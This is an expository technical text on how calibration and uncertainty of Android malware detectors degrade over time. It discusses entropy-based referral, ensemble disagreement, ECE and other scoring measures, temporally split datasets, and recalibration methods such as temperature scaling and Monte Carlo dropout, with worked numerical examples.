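An experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?*, suggests that missing strings do not explain all of this. They used Android apps from 2015 to 2021 and retrained a neural network every month on apps from the previous three months. One version kept the 20,000 strings selected in early 2015, while the other selected a new set each month. The number of different strings in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million, and by the end only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still occurred in any recent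 app. Yet the two versions performed almost equally well throughout, and the one with the old strings was slightly better in the later years. A third version that was never retrained got steadily worse.

So the old strings still contained enough information to recognise new malware, as long as the weights were up to date. This suggests that in a detector nobody retrains, outdated weights on known strings do more damage than missing new strings. But the experiment assumed plenty of correct labels every month. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues used less accurate labels with detectors that learn continuously, updating the strings did make a difference.

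Known strings can also disappear and come back. *Fast & Furious* (2022) tracked the list of strings in use over time and found that sms_received, which concerns incoming text messages, left and re-entered it many times. A weight learned while a string was common may be misleading when the string returns in different apps.

### Entropy is confidence on another scale

Predictive entropy is meant to show when a detector is unsure. If p is the malware probability, the entropy in bits is

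H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

| Logit | Probability of malware | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.130 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.004 |

If training doubles the weights twice, an app's logit rises from 2 to 8 and its entropy falls to less than a hundredth of what it was, even though the detector has no new information about the app.

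With two classes, entropy contains no information beyond confidence. Entropy is the same for p and 1 − p, so it depends only on how far the score is from 0.5. Its slope is −log₂(p / (1 − p)), which is negative for every p above 0.5, so entropy always falls as confidence rises. Sorting programs from highest to lowest entropy therefore gives the same order as sorting them from lowest to highest confidence, or from smallest to largest absolute logit.

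More generally, Herzog and colleagues point out that any strictly increasing transformation of confidence leaves the risk–coverage curve unchanged. This curve plots the error rate among the predictions a detector keeps, instead of referring, against the share it keeps. In a two-class detector, negative entropy and temperature scaling are both such transformations of confidence. A wrong prediction that ranks among the most confident therefore also ranks among those with the lowest entropy, and temperature scaling doesn't change its rank.

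Entropy and confidence are no longer equivalent when there are more than two classes. The probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same confidence as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but their entropy is 0.97 bits rather than 1.37. Entropy may therefore provide information beyond confidence for an image classifier with many classes, which it cannot do for a two-class malware detector.

Entropy is also calculated from the score, so errors in the score carry over to it. The apps in group B of the earlier example had a score of 0.90, which corresponds to 0.47 bits of entropy. Half of them were malware, so a calibrated score would have been 0.50, which corresponds to 1 bit. Entropy measures the uncertainty in the detector's output, which is useful to an analyst only if that output is roughly right.

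### What a referral threshold lets through

A company that uses entropy to decide which apps an analyst should review picks a threshold on old data and sends the analyst every app whose entropy is above it. With a threshold of 0.469 bits, for example, the analyst gets every app with a score between 0.10 and 0.90.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 apps in a month and refers 100 of them, with an average entropy of 0.90 bits. The detector misclassifies 20 of these. The company keeps the other 900 verdicts, which have an average entropy of 0.10 bits and include 9 errors. The next month, it receives similar apps plus 60 from a new malware family. The detector scores each of the 60 at 0.03, which gives an entropy of 0.19 bits, so the company keeps those verdicts, and all of them are wrong.

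| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Apps referred | 100 | 100 |
| Errors among verdicts kept | 9 of 900 (1%) | 69 of 960 (7%) |
| Share of all errors referred | 69% | 22% |
| Average entropy of all apps | 0.18 bits | 0.18 bits |

The analysts receive the same number of apps as before and find the same number of errors among them. To notice the problem, the company would have to check some of the apps it did not send them.

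Chen, Ding and Wagner report that in June 2014, two detectors missed every sample of the ransomware family Mecor, and that Mecor made up 47% of all the malware they missed that month. One of them, a linear detector, selected the apps with the least certain predictions for analysts to label. It selected no Mecor apps, so their scores must have been further from the decision threshold than those of the apps it did select. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell to 0.79 and stayed low for the rest of the year.

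The second detector, the neural network that places malware families near one another, chose apps for labelling by a different measure, which Chen, Ding and Wagner call pseudo loss. The detector predicts a label for each new app, then compares the app with training apps. The pseudo loss is high if, for instance, the detector calls the app benign but places it far from the benign training apps. This measure did select Mecor samples in June, and after retraining, the detector's F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in July.

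The advantage did not carry over to a later test. Herzog and colleagues applied both kinds of uncertainty to one version of this detector, on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, they took the 400 most uncertain apps, which were 11.7% of all apps on average. These included 27.4% of the month's errors when ranked by ordinary confidence, but only 17.2% when ranked by pseudo loss. Their version was trained differently from the original and on different apps, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

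Herzog and colleagues tested sixteen combinations of detector and uncertainty measure, and the best put 30.6% of the errors among those 400 apps. That is better than picking apps at random, but more than two thirds of the errors were elsewhere. Herzog and colleagues call an error "silent" when the detector's confidence is too high to trigger a referral. They also cite a benchmark by Ovadia and others in which uncertainty estimates became less reliable as the data shifted further, even where accuracy was still acceptable.

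### When several models disagree

A warning that differs from confidence has to come from something other than a single score. One option is to train several models and see whether they agree. If M models give an app the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with average p̄, there are three common measures of disagreement:

- the standard deviation of the probabilities;
- the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of each model's probability from p̄, where the divergence for model m is p_m log₂(p_m / p̄) + (1 − p_m) log₂((1 − p_m) / (1 − p̄));
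- the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, which is H(p̄) minus the average of H(p₁) to H(p_M).

The last two are always equal. Here are four apps, each scored by four models:

| Scores | Average | Entropy of the average | Mutual information | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
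| 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

The first two apps have the same average score and therefore the same entropy, but the models disagree only on the second, a difference that a single score cannot show. In the third row, each model is confident, and only comparing them shows that at least two must be wrong. But if the app in the last row is malware, all the models are wrong, and no measure in the table gives a warning.

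Unanimous errors are likely when new malware looks ordinary. Models trained on the same apps usually share the same list of strings, so a string missing from one model's list is missing from the others. If the app's remaining strings are typical of benign apps, each model is likely to classify it as benign. The Bayesian last layer has the same weakness because its variance depends on φ, which the network computes from the known strings. An app whose known strings are ordinary therefore gets an ordinary φ and a small variance.

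Even where inputs can grow without limit, models may not disagree more as inputs move farther from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà proved that four uncertainty measures, the highest class probability, the variance between models, the entropy and the mutual information, settle at fixed values as one feature grows. They assume that, in the outermost region, every feature affects every logit in each model. With two classes, each model's probability usually ends at 0 or 1. If half of the models end at each extreme, the mutual information stays at 1 bit, and if they all end at the same extreme, it falls to zero.

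Ulmer and Cinà tested several models on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. A single network, an ordinary ensemble and a network that randomly switches off some of its units all had large areas where uncertainty stayed constant. An ensemble trained to make its members differ was a partial exception, so diversity among the models seems to matter more than their number. However, Ulmer and Cinà caution that even diverse ensembles often fail to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably.

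### Average entropy as a sign of change

Entropy has worked better as a signal about a whole batch of data. In *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared image collections that differed to varying degrees from a classifier's training data. On collections with higher average entropy, the classifier gave the correct label a lower probability on average. The researchers used this relationship to improve conformal prediction, which returns every label whose score exceeds a threshold instead of a single label. The threshold is chosen on old data so that the returned set contains the correct label for, say, 90% of images.

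On shifted images, the sets contain the correct label less often. Kasa and colleagues therefore compute the entropy of every new image and find the value that 90% of the images fall below. They multiply all label scores by this value, or by its square, but never by less than 1. More labels then pass the threshold, so the sets grow. The method doesn't require labels for the new images.

With the squared version, the share of sets that contained the correct label rose from 81% to 91% on a newer collection of ordinary photos, and from 50% to 72% on paintings, toys and other renditions. The average set grew from 2.5 to 7.6 labels on the photos and from 3.4 to 23.3 on the renditions. On the hardest collection, the share rose only from 3% to 27%. A version that also retrains the classifier on the new images to lower its entropy reached 80% on the renditions and 30% on the hardest collection.

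The exact formula would have no effect on a malware detector, because entropy over two classes is at most 1 bit (0.69 nats), so the multiplier would always be 1. One could instead compare the new month's average entropy with the old average, but it is less clear for malware than for images that entropy rises when accuracy falls. In the example of the 60 new malicious apps, average entropy stayed at 0.18 bits while errors rose from 29 to 89.

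Average entropy can also rise while a detector stays calibrated. If the detector correctly scores some apps at 0.50 and more such apps arrive, its average entropy goes up. A change in average entropy is evidence that the population of programs has changed, but an analyst cannot tell from it which verdicts are wrong or whether the detector has lost calibration.

Herzog and colleagues' experiment suggests how such a signal might behave on real apps. Every month, they reset each detector's referral threshold so that it would have referred 400 apps a month over the previous six months. If apps had started to look much more uncertain, referrals would have risen well above the target. Instead, for thirteen of the sixteen combinations, referrals averaged between 8.9% and 11.4% of apps, slightly below the target of 11.7%, partly because fewer apps arrived over time. For one of the other three, CADE's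 detector with ordinary confidence, referrals were about twice the target, at 23.6%. Meanwhile, every detector's F1 score fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month.

A company that monitors average entropy can still treat a sudden rise as a reason to collect new labels. It should choose some of the apps to label at random from all those that arrived that month, because labeling only the most uncertain apps would miss the confident errors.

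## How is the loss of calibration measured across time?

Once a company has labels for a random sample of a month's apps, it can compare the detector's scores with what those apps turned out to be. Researchers do the same with collections of older apps, whose labels already exist. They mostly use three formulas. For N apps with scores pᵢ and labels yᵢ (1 for malware, 0 for benign),

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

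NLL = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |m − s|

Lower is better for all three measures. The ECE sums over bins of apps with similar scores. In each bin, n is the number of apps, m is the share that are malware, and s is the average score.

The NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A malicious app scored 0.05 adds 0.90 to the Brier sum and 3.0 to the NLL sum. If its score is 0.0001, it adds 1.0 to the Brier sum and 9.2 to the NLL sum. A single app can add at most 1 to the Brier sum, but there is no limit to what it can add to the NLL sum.

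Both are proper scoring rules, so a detector scores best on average by giving every app its true probability of being malware. The ECE lacks this property. For example, it is 0 for the detector mentioned earlier that gives every app the overall share of malware as its probability. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) recalibrated models that predict ad clicks, and the ECE and the NLL moved in opposite directions in 9 of 48 cases.

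The Brier score and the NLL are harder to compare between months because they change with the share of malware. A detector that predicts the month's true malware share for every app gets a Brier score of 0.09 in a month with 10% malware and 0.048 in a month with 5%. Liu faced the same problem with click rates and divided each NLL by the NLL of always predicting the true click rate.

### Malware probability or confidence

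Researchers use the name ECE for two quantities. Li and colleagues compare the average malware probability in each bin with the share of malware, as in the formula above. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the other common version, which compares the average confidence in the predicted label with the share of correct predictions. Li and colleagues write "conf" for the average malware probability, which makes the two versions easier to confuse.

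Suppose a detector gives 100 apps a malware probability of 0.90, and 80 of them are malware. It gives another 100 apps a probability of 0.10, and none of them are malware. In both bins, the predicted probability differs from the actual share of malware by 0.10, so the ECE on malware probability is 0.10. But the detector's confidence in its predicted label is 0.90 for all 200 apps, and it is right about 180 of them, so the ECE on confidence is 0. A company that blocks the apps scored 0.90 would block 20 harmless apps, twice as many as it expects.

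If the bins are symmetric around 0.5, the ECE on confidence is never larger than the ECE on malware probability, because errors on the benign side can cancel errors on the malware side. The ECE on malware probability is therefore the safer choice for anyone who blocks apps automatically.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the share of malware in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident detector's points lie above the diagonal at low scores, where there is more malware than the scores imply, and below it at high scores, where there is less. Detector B, the overconfident hypothetical detector described earlier, has this pattern. Of the apps it scores 0.02, 6% are malware, and of those it scores 0.98, 80% are. Its ECE is 0.076. If a diagram instead plots accuracy against confidence, overconfidence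 always puts points below the diagonal.

The points alone don't show how many apps are in each bin. Li and colleagues drew five-bin diagrams for four neural-network detectors, tested on apps from the same collection as the training data. Most benign apps fell into the lowest bin and most malicious ones into the highest. DeepDroid, which reads the sequence of instructions in an app's code, was closest to the diagonal but only third best by ECE. Its advantage was in the middle bins, which held few apps and so had little effect on the ECE.

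### How the ECE can miss undetected malware

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 apps. It gives 900 benign apps a score of 0.01, 60 malicious apps 0.98 and the other 40 malicious apps 0.05. It has missed 40% of the malware, and each time it was 95% confident that the app was benign. With one bin below 0.5 and one above, the ECE on malware probability is as follows:

| Bin | Apps | Average score | Share of malware | Gap | Gap × share of apps |
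|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 940 | 0.012 | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| Above 0.5 | 60 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.001 |

The ECE is 0.030, which looks like good calibration. Computed on confidence, with all apps in one bin, the ECE is 0.028. The missed malware shares a bin with 900 benign apps, so it barely changes the bin's average. Even if the 40 missed malware apps had their own bin, its gap would be 0.95 but its weight only 4%, and the ECE would be 0.048.

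Li and colleagues propose versions that are less sensitive to the large number of benign apps. The balanced Brier score is the average of two Brier scores, one for the benign apps and one for the malicious apps, and the balanced NLL works in the same way. In the example they differ greatly from the ordinary versions:

| Measure | Ordinary | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.036 | 0.181 |
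| NLL | 0.130 | 0.610 |

The same thing happened on real apps. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features, missed 3.9% of the malware in Li and colleagues' test and wrongly flagged 0.31% of benign apps. Its NLL was 0.100 and its balanced NLL was 0.329.

Li and colleagues also use an unweighted ECE, which gives every bin the same weight. This balances the bins, not the classes, so the result depends heavily on the bin boundaries. In the example, it is 0.025 with two bins, lower than the ordinary ECE, and 0.327 with three, when the 40 missed apps have their own bin. For people who want to avoid large errors, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* suggests the maximum gap over all bins. This has the same weakness, as it is 0.031 with two bins and 0.95 with three.

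The balanced Brier score and NLL cannot replace the ordinary ones, because they reward scores that would be right if half of all apps were malware. When 10% of apps are malware, a detector that scores every app 0.10 is calibrated, but its balanced Brier score is 0.41, while a detector that scores every app 0.50 gets a better (lower) 0.25. The simplest addition to the ordinary measures is the share of malware that the detector confidently called benign, which is 40% in the example.

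Liu also reports the signed bias, which is the average score minus the observed rate. Unlike the measures above, it gives the direction of the error. In the example it is 0.070 − 0.100 = −0.030, so the detector underestimates how much malware there is.

### Small months

Even a perfectly calibrated detector almost never has an ECE of 0, because the share of malware in each bin varies by chance and the ECE counts every deviation as an error. Detector A, the calibrated hypothetical detector, would have an average ECE of about 0.011 in samples of 1,000 apps. In samples of 100 apps, its average would be about 0.034, which is higher than the ECE in the example with the missed malware.

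Using more bins leaves fewer apps in each, which increases the error from chance, while using fewer bins groups together apps with different problems, as happened with the missed malware. Researchers should therefore keep the bins fixed when they compare months, and avoid directly comparing the ECE from a month with few apps to the ECE from a month with many.

To show the uncertainty, Li and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of each month's apps, each as large as the original, and plotted the range that contained 95% of the results. Resampling doesn't remove the upward bias in the ECE, since the resamples are just as small. One can estimate the bias by assuming that the detector is calibrated, drawing a random label for each app using its score as the probability of malware, computing the ECE, and repeating this many times. An ECE well above these simulated values is evidence of real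 miscalibration.

Analysts can also accumulate evidence of miscalibration from app to app instead of starting afresh each month. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total and raises an alarm when outcomes no longer match the predictions. The chart needs only the scores and the labels, but the analyst must decide beforehand how large a change in the log odds matters.

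### Splitting the apps by date

Many malware studies have tested detectors on a random part of the same collection that they trained on. Pendlebury, Pierazzi, Jordaney and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that this inflates the results and proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the benign and malicious apps must come from the same time window.
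3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in the real world.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, measured how time affects malware detectors' performance, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, 10% of them malware. Ten-fold cross-validation shuffles the apps, divides them into ten parts and tests each part with a detector trained on the other nine. Under this method, the F1 score was 0.85 for Drebin and 0.84 for DeepDrebin. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on the next four years, the average F1 score fell to 0.50 and 0.49.

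Random splits overstate how well a detector will perform in use because apps in the same malware family resemble one another. After shuffling, the training set contains examples of almost every family in the test set, including families that did not exist when the oldest apps appeared. A detector in use has no training examples of families that emerge later.

Liu measured how a random split affects calibration estimates, using 40 million advertising impressions from ten days in 2014. With a random split, the ECE of a logistic regression (computed on the click probability) was 55% to 62% of its value on the first day after training. For two neural networks, this ratio varied too much between training runs to support a conclusion. The ECE did not grow steadily with the number of days since training. Ten days of advertising data are a poor substitute for years of malware data, but the logistic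 regression result shows that a random split can underestimate calibration error on later data by almost half.

If the benign and malicious apps come from different periods, a detector can learn to recognise the period, for example from newer Android functions. This doesn't always inflate its score. In Kan and colleagues' test, Drebin's F1 score was 0.30 when the periods differed and 0.47 when they matched.

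The third rule affects calibration directly. In a test set with equal numbers of benign and malicious apps, a detector calibrated at a 10% share of malware would look underconfident, because 98.8% of the apps it scores 0.90 would be malware, according to the odds correction for label shift. Pendlebury and colleagues list estimates of the real share of about 6% from a company, 8% from a measurement study, 6% to 10% from Google, and 18.8% for AndroZoo, a large public archive of Android apps. They settled on 10%.

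To summarise many months in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is a detector's result in month k, then over N months

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

F1 scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in three successive months give an AUT of (0.70 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.625. The formula also works for the Brier score or the ECE, but the best value is then 0 instead of 1.

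An AUT can hide changes from year to year. Drebin and DeepDrebin had almost equal AUTs over the four years, but DeepDrebin was ahead in the second year (0.55 against 0.51) and behind in the third (0.35 against 0.39). The AUT also gives every month the same weight, however few apps it contains. Chow and colleagues found that a widely used collection had only 75 samples for December 2016. Excluding that month raised one detector's AUT from 0.46 to 0.49.

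### Where the calibration set sits in time

Temperature scaling and similar corrections need labelled apps that the detector did not train on. The three TESSERACT rules do not specify what period those apps should come from, and the choice changes what the test measures.

| Source of the calibration apps | What the test then measures |
|---|---|
| Held-out apps from the training period | How a correction ages if it has never met newer apps |
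| The months just after the training apps | How a correction ages if it has already met some change |
| The latest labelled months before each test month | How well repeated recalibration works |
| The test month itself | How much of the error any such correction could remove |

Li and colleagues chose the first option and set aside 8.33% of their 2014 apps. Kan and colleagues held back the last four months of the training period, but used them to choose the share of malware for training, not to calibrate scores. Later apps give a more realistic estimate of future errors, but they cannot then be used for training.

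The fourth option can't be used in practice because the labels arrive too late, but it shows how much of the error rescaling the scores could remove. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) applied it to loans and removed 64% to 93% of the ECE, so most of the error there came from the scale of the scores. If a large gap remained for malware after such a correction, a better temperature would not close it.

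A calibration set close to the test period can work well on average but fall short for malware. *VX-One* (2026) set a conformal threshold using 120,000 Windows programs from six weeks, aiming for the returned set of labels to include the correct one for 90% of programs. In twelve later weeks, this coverage stayed between 89.5% and 93.5% overall. It never fell below 90.5% for benign programs, but it fell to 88.4% for malicious ones in the worst week.

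### The choice of apps

Detectors can score differently on two collections that both follow the TESSERACT rules. Chow and colleagues tested five detectors on APIGraph and Transcendent, the two Android collections whose malware families they had compared. Over the same years, 2014 to 2018, every detector had higher F1 scores on APIGraph. Their study, which first appeared as *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, traces such differences to five choices that researchers make when they assemble and split their data.

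A wrong date can put an app in the wrong month, or put a future app in the training set. An Android app's code file carries a modification date, but attackers can change it, and Android's developer tools have removed it by default since 2016. VirusTotal and AndroZoo record when they first received an app, which may be long after its release. Chow and colleagues compared these dates with the upload dates of 430,000 Google Play apps. For malware from 2023, VirusTotal's dates matched the upload dates no better than random later dates did. Chow and colleagues recommend using the market's own upload date.

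A detector's measured performance depends on which years are used for training and testing. Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on one year of the Transcendent dataset and tested it on the next, for four successive pairs of years. The AUT was 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. MalScan, a detector based on which functions call which others, scored far below Drebin on the first three pairs but above it on the last, so a researcher who tested only the last pair would have picked the wrong detector. Chow and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation over all such pairs.

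**App markets.** Nearly all of APIGraph's benign apps come from Google Play, and 82% of its malware comes from VirusShare, an archive of malware samples. Chow and colleagues tested a similar mix, with benign apps from Google Play and malware from other markets, and Drebin's F1 score was 0.90. When they swapped the markets in the test set, the F1 score fell to 0.08 because the detector had mostly learned where apps came from. Its output was in effect the probability that an app came from a certain market. They conclude that benign apps and malware must come from the same markets.

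Researchers usually call an app benign if no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flags it, and malware if the number of engines that flag it reaches a threshold. They discard the apps in between. Transcendent uses a threshold of 4 and APIGraph uses 15. In AndroZoo, a threshold of 4 discards over 56% of the apps flagged by at least one engine.

This changes the measured calibration even if the detector and the apps stay the same. Suppose a detector gives each of 100 apps a score of 0.70. Of these apps, 10 have no alarms, 30 have one, 20 have two or three, 25 have 4 to 14, and 15 have at least 15.

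| Threshold | Apps kept | Malware among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 86% |
| 4 | 50 | 80% |
| 15 | 25 | 60% |

The detector looks underconfident at a threshold of 2 or 4 and overconfident at 15. Chow and colleagues recommend 2, the lowest value at which earlier research found the labels stable. When they rebuilt APIGraph with that threshold, one detector's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

Chow and colleagues calculate the smallest representative samples of malware and benign apps separately, then add benign apps until there are nine for each malicious one. Without the added benign apps, 42% of the sample was malware, and Drebin's average AUT was 0.59 instead of 0.43.

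Hypercube, a dataset built on these choices, contains 196,450 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. It uses upload dates, a threshold of 2 and 10% malware. The collection stops at 2023 to give the antivirus labels time to settle. The 10% figure is a 2019 estimate that may be out of date, and random sampling leaves out many rare malware families.

Two other collections cover a much longer period, 2013 to 2025 without 2015, but differ more from a real market.

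| Collection | Apps | Years | Malware threshold | Share of malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | 320,001 | 2012–2018 | 15 | 10% |
| Transcendent | 259,230 | 2014–2018 | 4 | 10% |
| Hypercube | 196,450 | 2021–2023 | 2 | 10% |
| LAMDA | 1,008,381 | 2013–2025 | 4 | 37% |
| McNdroid | 858,859 | 2013–2025 | 4 | more balanced than in real use |

To test calibration on LAMDA at a 10% share of malware, one can give each malicious app about 0.19 times the weight of a benign one. LAMDA also leaks a little information from the future, because the list of strings that the detectors use as features comes from the training portions of all years. LAMDA spans enough years to show that detectors can partly recover after getting worse. In tests by Haque and colleagues, the F1 scores of detectors trained on 2013 and 2014 data fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and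 fell again between 2023 and 2024.

McNdroid avoids that leak because its strings all come from 2013. Kamol and colleagues describe each app by its contents, its behaviour in a sandbox and its function calls. They dropped every app for which any of these analyses failed, which reduced about 1.5 million apps to 858,859 and may have removed malware that is hard to analyse. They publish the number of antivirus alarms for each app, so other researchers can raise the threshold, but they can't lower it to 2 because the dataset excludes apps with one to three alarms.

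Kamol and colleagues also looked at apps whose labels antivirus companies later revised. Among apps from 2016, the predictions of a detector that used the apps' contents had an average entropy of 0.48 for revised apps and 0.34 for the others. In later years the difference almost disappeared, though there were few revised apps to compare. Where there is such a difference, label errors are most common among uncertain predictions, so they distort the middle of a reliability diagram most.

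### A monthly calibration test

A sound test on Android apps could go as follows:

1. Take benign and malicious apps from the same market, and date them by their upload to it. Test other markets separately.
2. Use antivirus labels that have had at least a year to settle. Repeat the test with thresholds of 2 and 4, and report how many apps each one discards.
3. Train on the oldest apps, calibrate on a later window and test on every month after that. Take the list of features from the training apps only, and publish the dates of all three periods.
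4. Keep malware near its real share in every test month, by sampling or by weighting. Since nobody knows the share exactly, repeat the test at 5% and 15%.
5. For each month, report the Brier score, the NLL, the ECE on malware probability with fixed bins, the signed bias and the share of malware scored below 0.10. Add a reliability diagram with the number of apps in each bin.
6. Simulate labels from the scores to find out how large the ECE would be by chance. Combine months with fewer than about 100 malicious apps, since even with 100 the standard error of the share of missed malware can reach 5 percentage points.
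7. Recalibrate on each test month's own labels, only to learn how much of the error such a correction could remove.
8. Move all the dates forward by a year and repeat. Publish every month's results along with the mean and the spread.

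## Which calibration methods exist, and how does each act on unfamiliar inputs?

To get better scores, developers can rescale the output of one trained network or average the outputs of several. Li and colleagues tried both approaches on their four Android detectors, using temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational Bayesian inference, deep ensembles and weighted ensembles.

### Temperature scaling

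Temperature scaling divides every logit z by one positive number, the temperature T:

q = σ(z / T).

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves every score away from it. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the method also works if only the probability p is available, because

q = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75.

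Temperature scaling leaves the detector's weights unchanged. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled programs the detector did not train on. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found T in about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second. On the image collection CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, using calibration images from the same distribution as the test images.

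Mattei and Loureiro prove that, at the best temperature, the average NLL on the calibration programs equals the average entropy of the rescaled scores. The detector is then as uncertain on average as its performance on those programs justifies. If a later month brings more errors but the same average entropy, as in the earlier example of the 60 new malicious apps, the two averages no longer match, but the temperature does not change.

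If a detector makes no mistakes on the calibration programs, the NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fitted scores go to 0 or 1. This can easily happen with accurate detectors, since one that is right 99.5% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 200 programs. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting T fall below 1.

### Why one temperature cannot single out unfamiliar programs

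Suppose all of a detector's logits are 8 or −8, and 1.8% of its verdicts on the calibration apps are wrong. By the earlier formula, the best size for the logits is ln(0.982 / 0.018) = 4, so the fitted temperature is 2. If the detector then gives an unfamiliar but harmless app a logit of 8, temperature scaling lowers the app's malware score from 0.9997 to 0.982. A well-known trojan with a logit of 8 also gets 0.982, because temperature scaling uses nothing about an app except its logit.

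A much higher temperature would make the wrong prediction less confident, but it would do the same to all the correct ones:

| Logit | Original score | Score with T = 2 | Score with T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.550 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.599 |

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, which changes neither the sign nor the order of the logits, so the detector misses the same malware as before and its errors keep their rank. It can change how many apps an analyst sees if the referral thresholds stay fixed. If the company refers every app scored between 0.10 and 0.90, T = 2 adds the apps whose logits are between 2.2 and 4.4 in absolute value, which still leaves out the wrong prediction at logit 8.

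If 20% of the verdicts were wrong in a later month, the best temperature would be 5.8 instead of 2. Finding the new temperature requires recent labels.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, on held-out programs and converts the detector's logit z into a score q = σ(az + b). The constant b can correct for a change in the share of malware, which temperature scaling cannot do, but it can also change verdicts. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.75, a program with a logit of 1 gets a score of 0.44, so its verdict changes from malware to benign.

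Detectors built from decision trees may not have a logit. In a random forest, the score can be the share of trees that vote for malware. If all the trees agree, the score is exactly 0 or 1, and temperature scaling cannot change it. Developers can instead apply Platt scaling directly to the vote share, or use isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the value of a non-decreasing step function fitted to minimize squared error on held-out programs.

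Suppose four equally large groups of apps score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and contain 10%, 30%, 25% and 90% malware. The third group has a lower share of malware than the second, so isotonic regression merges the two and gives both a score of 0.275. The apps that scored 0.6 now count as benign. An unfamiliar app that scores 0.8 gets a calibrated score of 0.90, whatever it contains. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually matched or beat isotonic regression, but they tested only neural networks, so their ranking may not hold for tree-based models.

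### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of the inputs to a layer to zero at each step, so that a network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs each app through the network M times and averages the results:

p(x) = (1/M) Σ σ(z_m(x)),

where z_m is the logit in run m. The average approximates a Bayesian prediction, which would weigh every possible set of weights by how well it explains the training data. Li and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.4 and ten runs. The method fits the network's weights on the training apps and needs no separate calibration set. It stores only one network, but each prediction costs ten times as much.

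Two apps can each have a logit of −4 in a single-layer detector, one from 40 strings with a weight of −0.1 each and the other from one string with a weight of −4. Dropout removes each string 40% of the time and divides the weights of the rest by 0.6 to keep the average logit the same. The first app's logit hardly varies, so its average score stays at about 0.02. The second app's logit is 0 in 40% of runs and −6.67 in the others, so its average score is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.20.

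Dropout has made the detector less sure about the app whose verdict depends on one string. That may be useful, but depending on one string is not the same as being unfamiliar. The 40 strings could come from an advertising library that few training apps contained, and the score would still be 0.02.

### Variational Bayesian inference

Variational Bayesian inference replaces each weight with a Gaussian distribution, and training fits its mean and its standard deviation. The loss is

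E[total NLL on the training apps] + KL(q ‖ prior),

where q is the fitted distribution of the weights, the average runs over weights drawn from q, and the prior is a distribution that the developer chose before training. The KL divergence grows as q moves away from the prior. To score an app, the detector draws M sets of weights and averages the M probabilities, as in Monte Carlo dropout.

A weight's distribution can narrow during training only if the matching string occurs in the training apps. The weight for a string found in thousands of apps has a narrow distribution, while the weight for a rare string keeps one close to the prior. This gives the method some information about unfamiliarity that dropout lacks. If the 40 advertising strings are common and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.05, the logit has a variance of 0.1 and the average score is about 0.02. If the strings are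 rare and the standard deviations are 0.5, the variance is 10 and the average score rises to about 0.14, using the approximation from Kristiadi and colleagues.

The detector ignores strings that appear in no training app, so they add no variance. It therefore still confidently labels a new malware family benign if the family's known strings are all common in benign apps.

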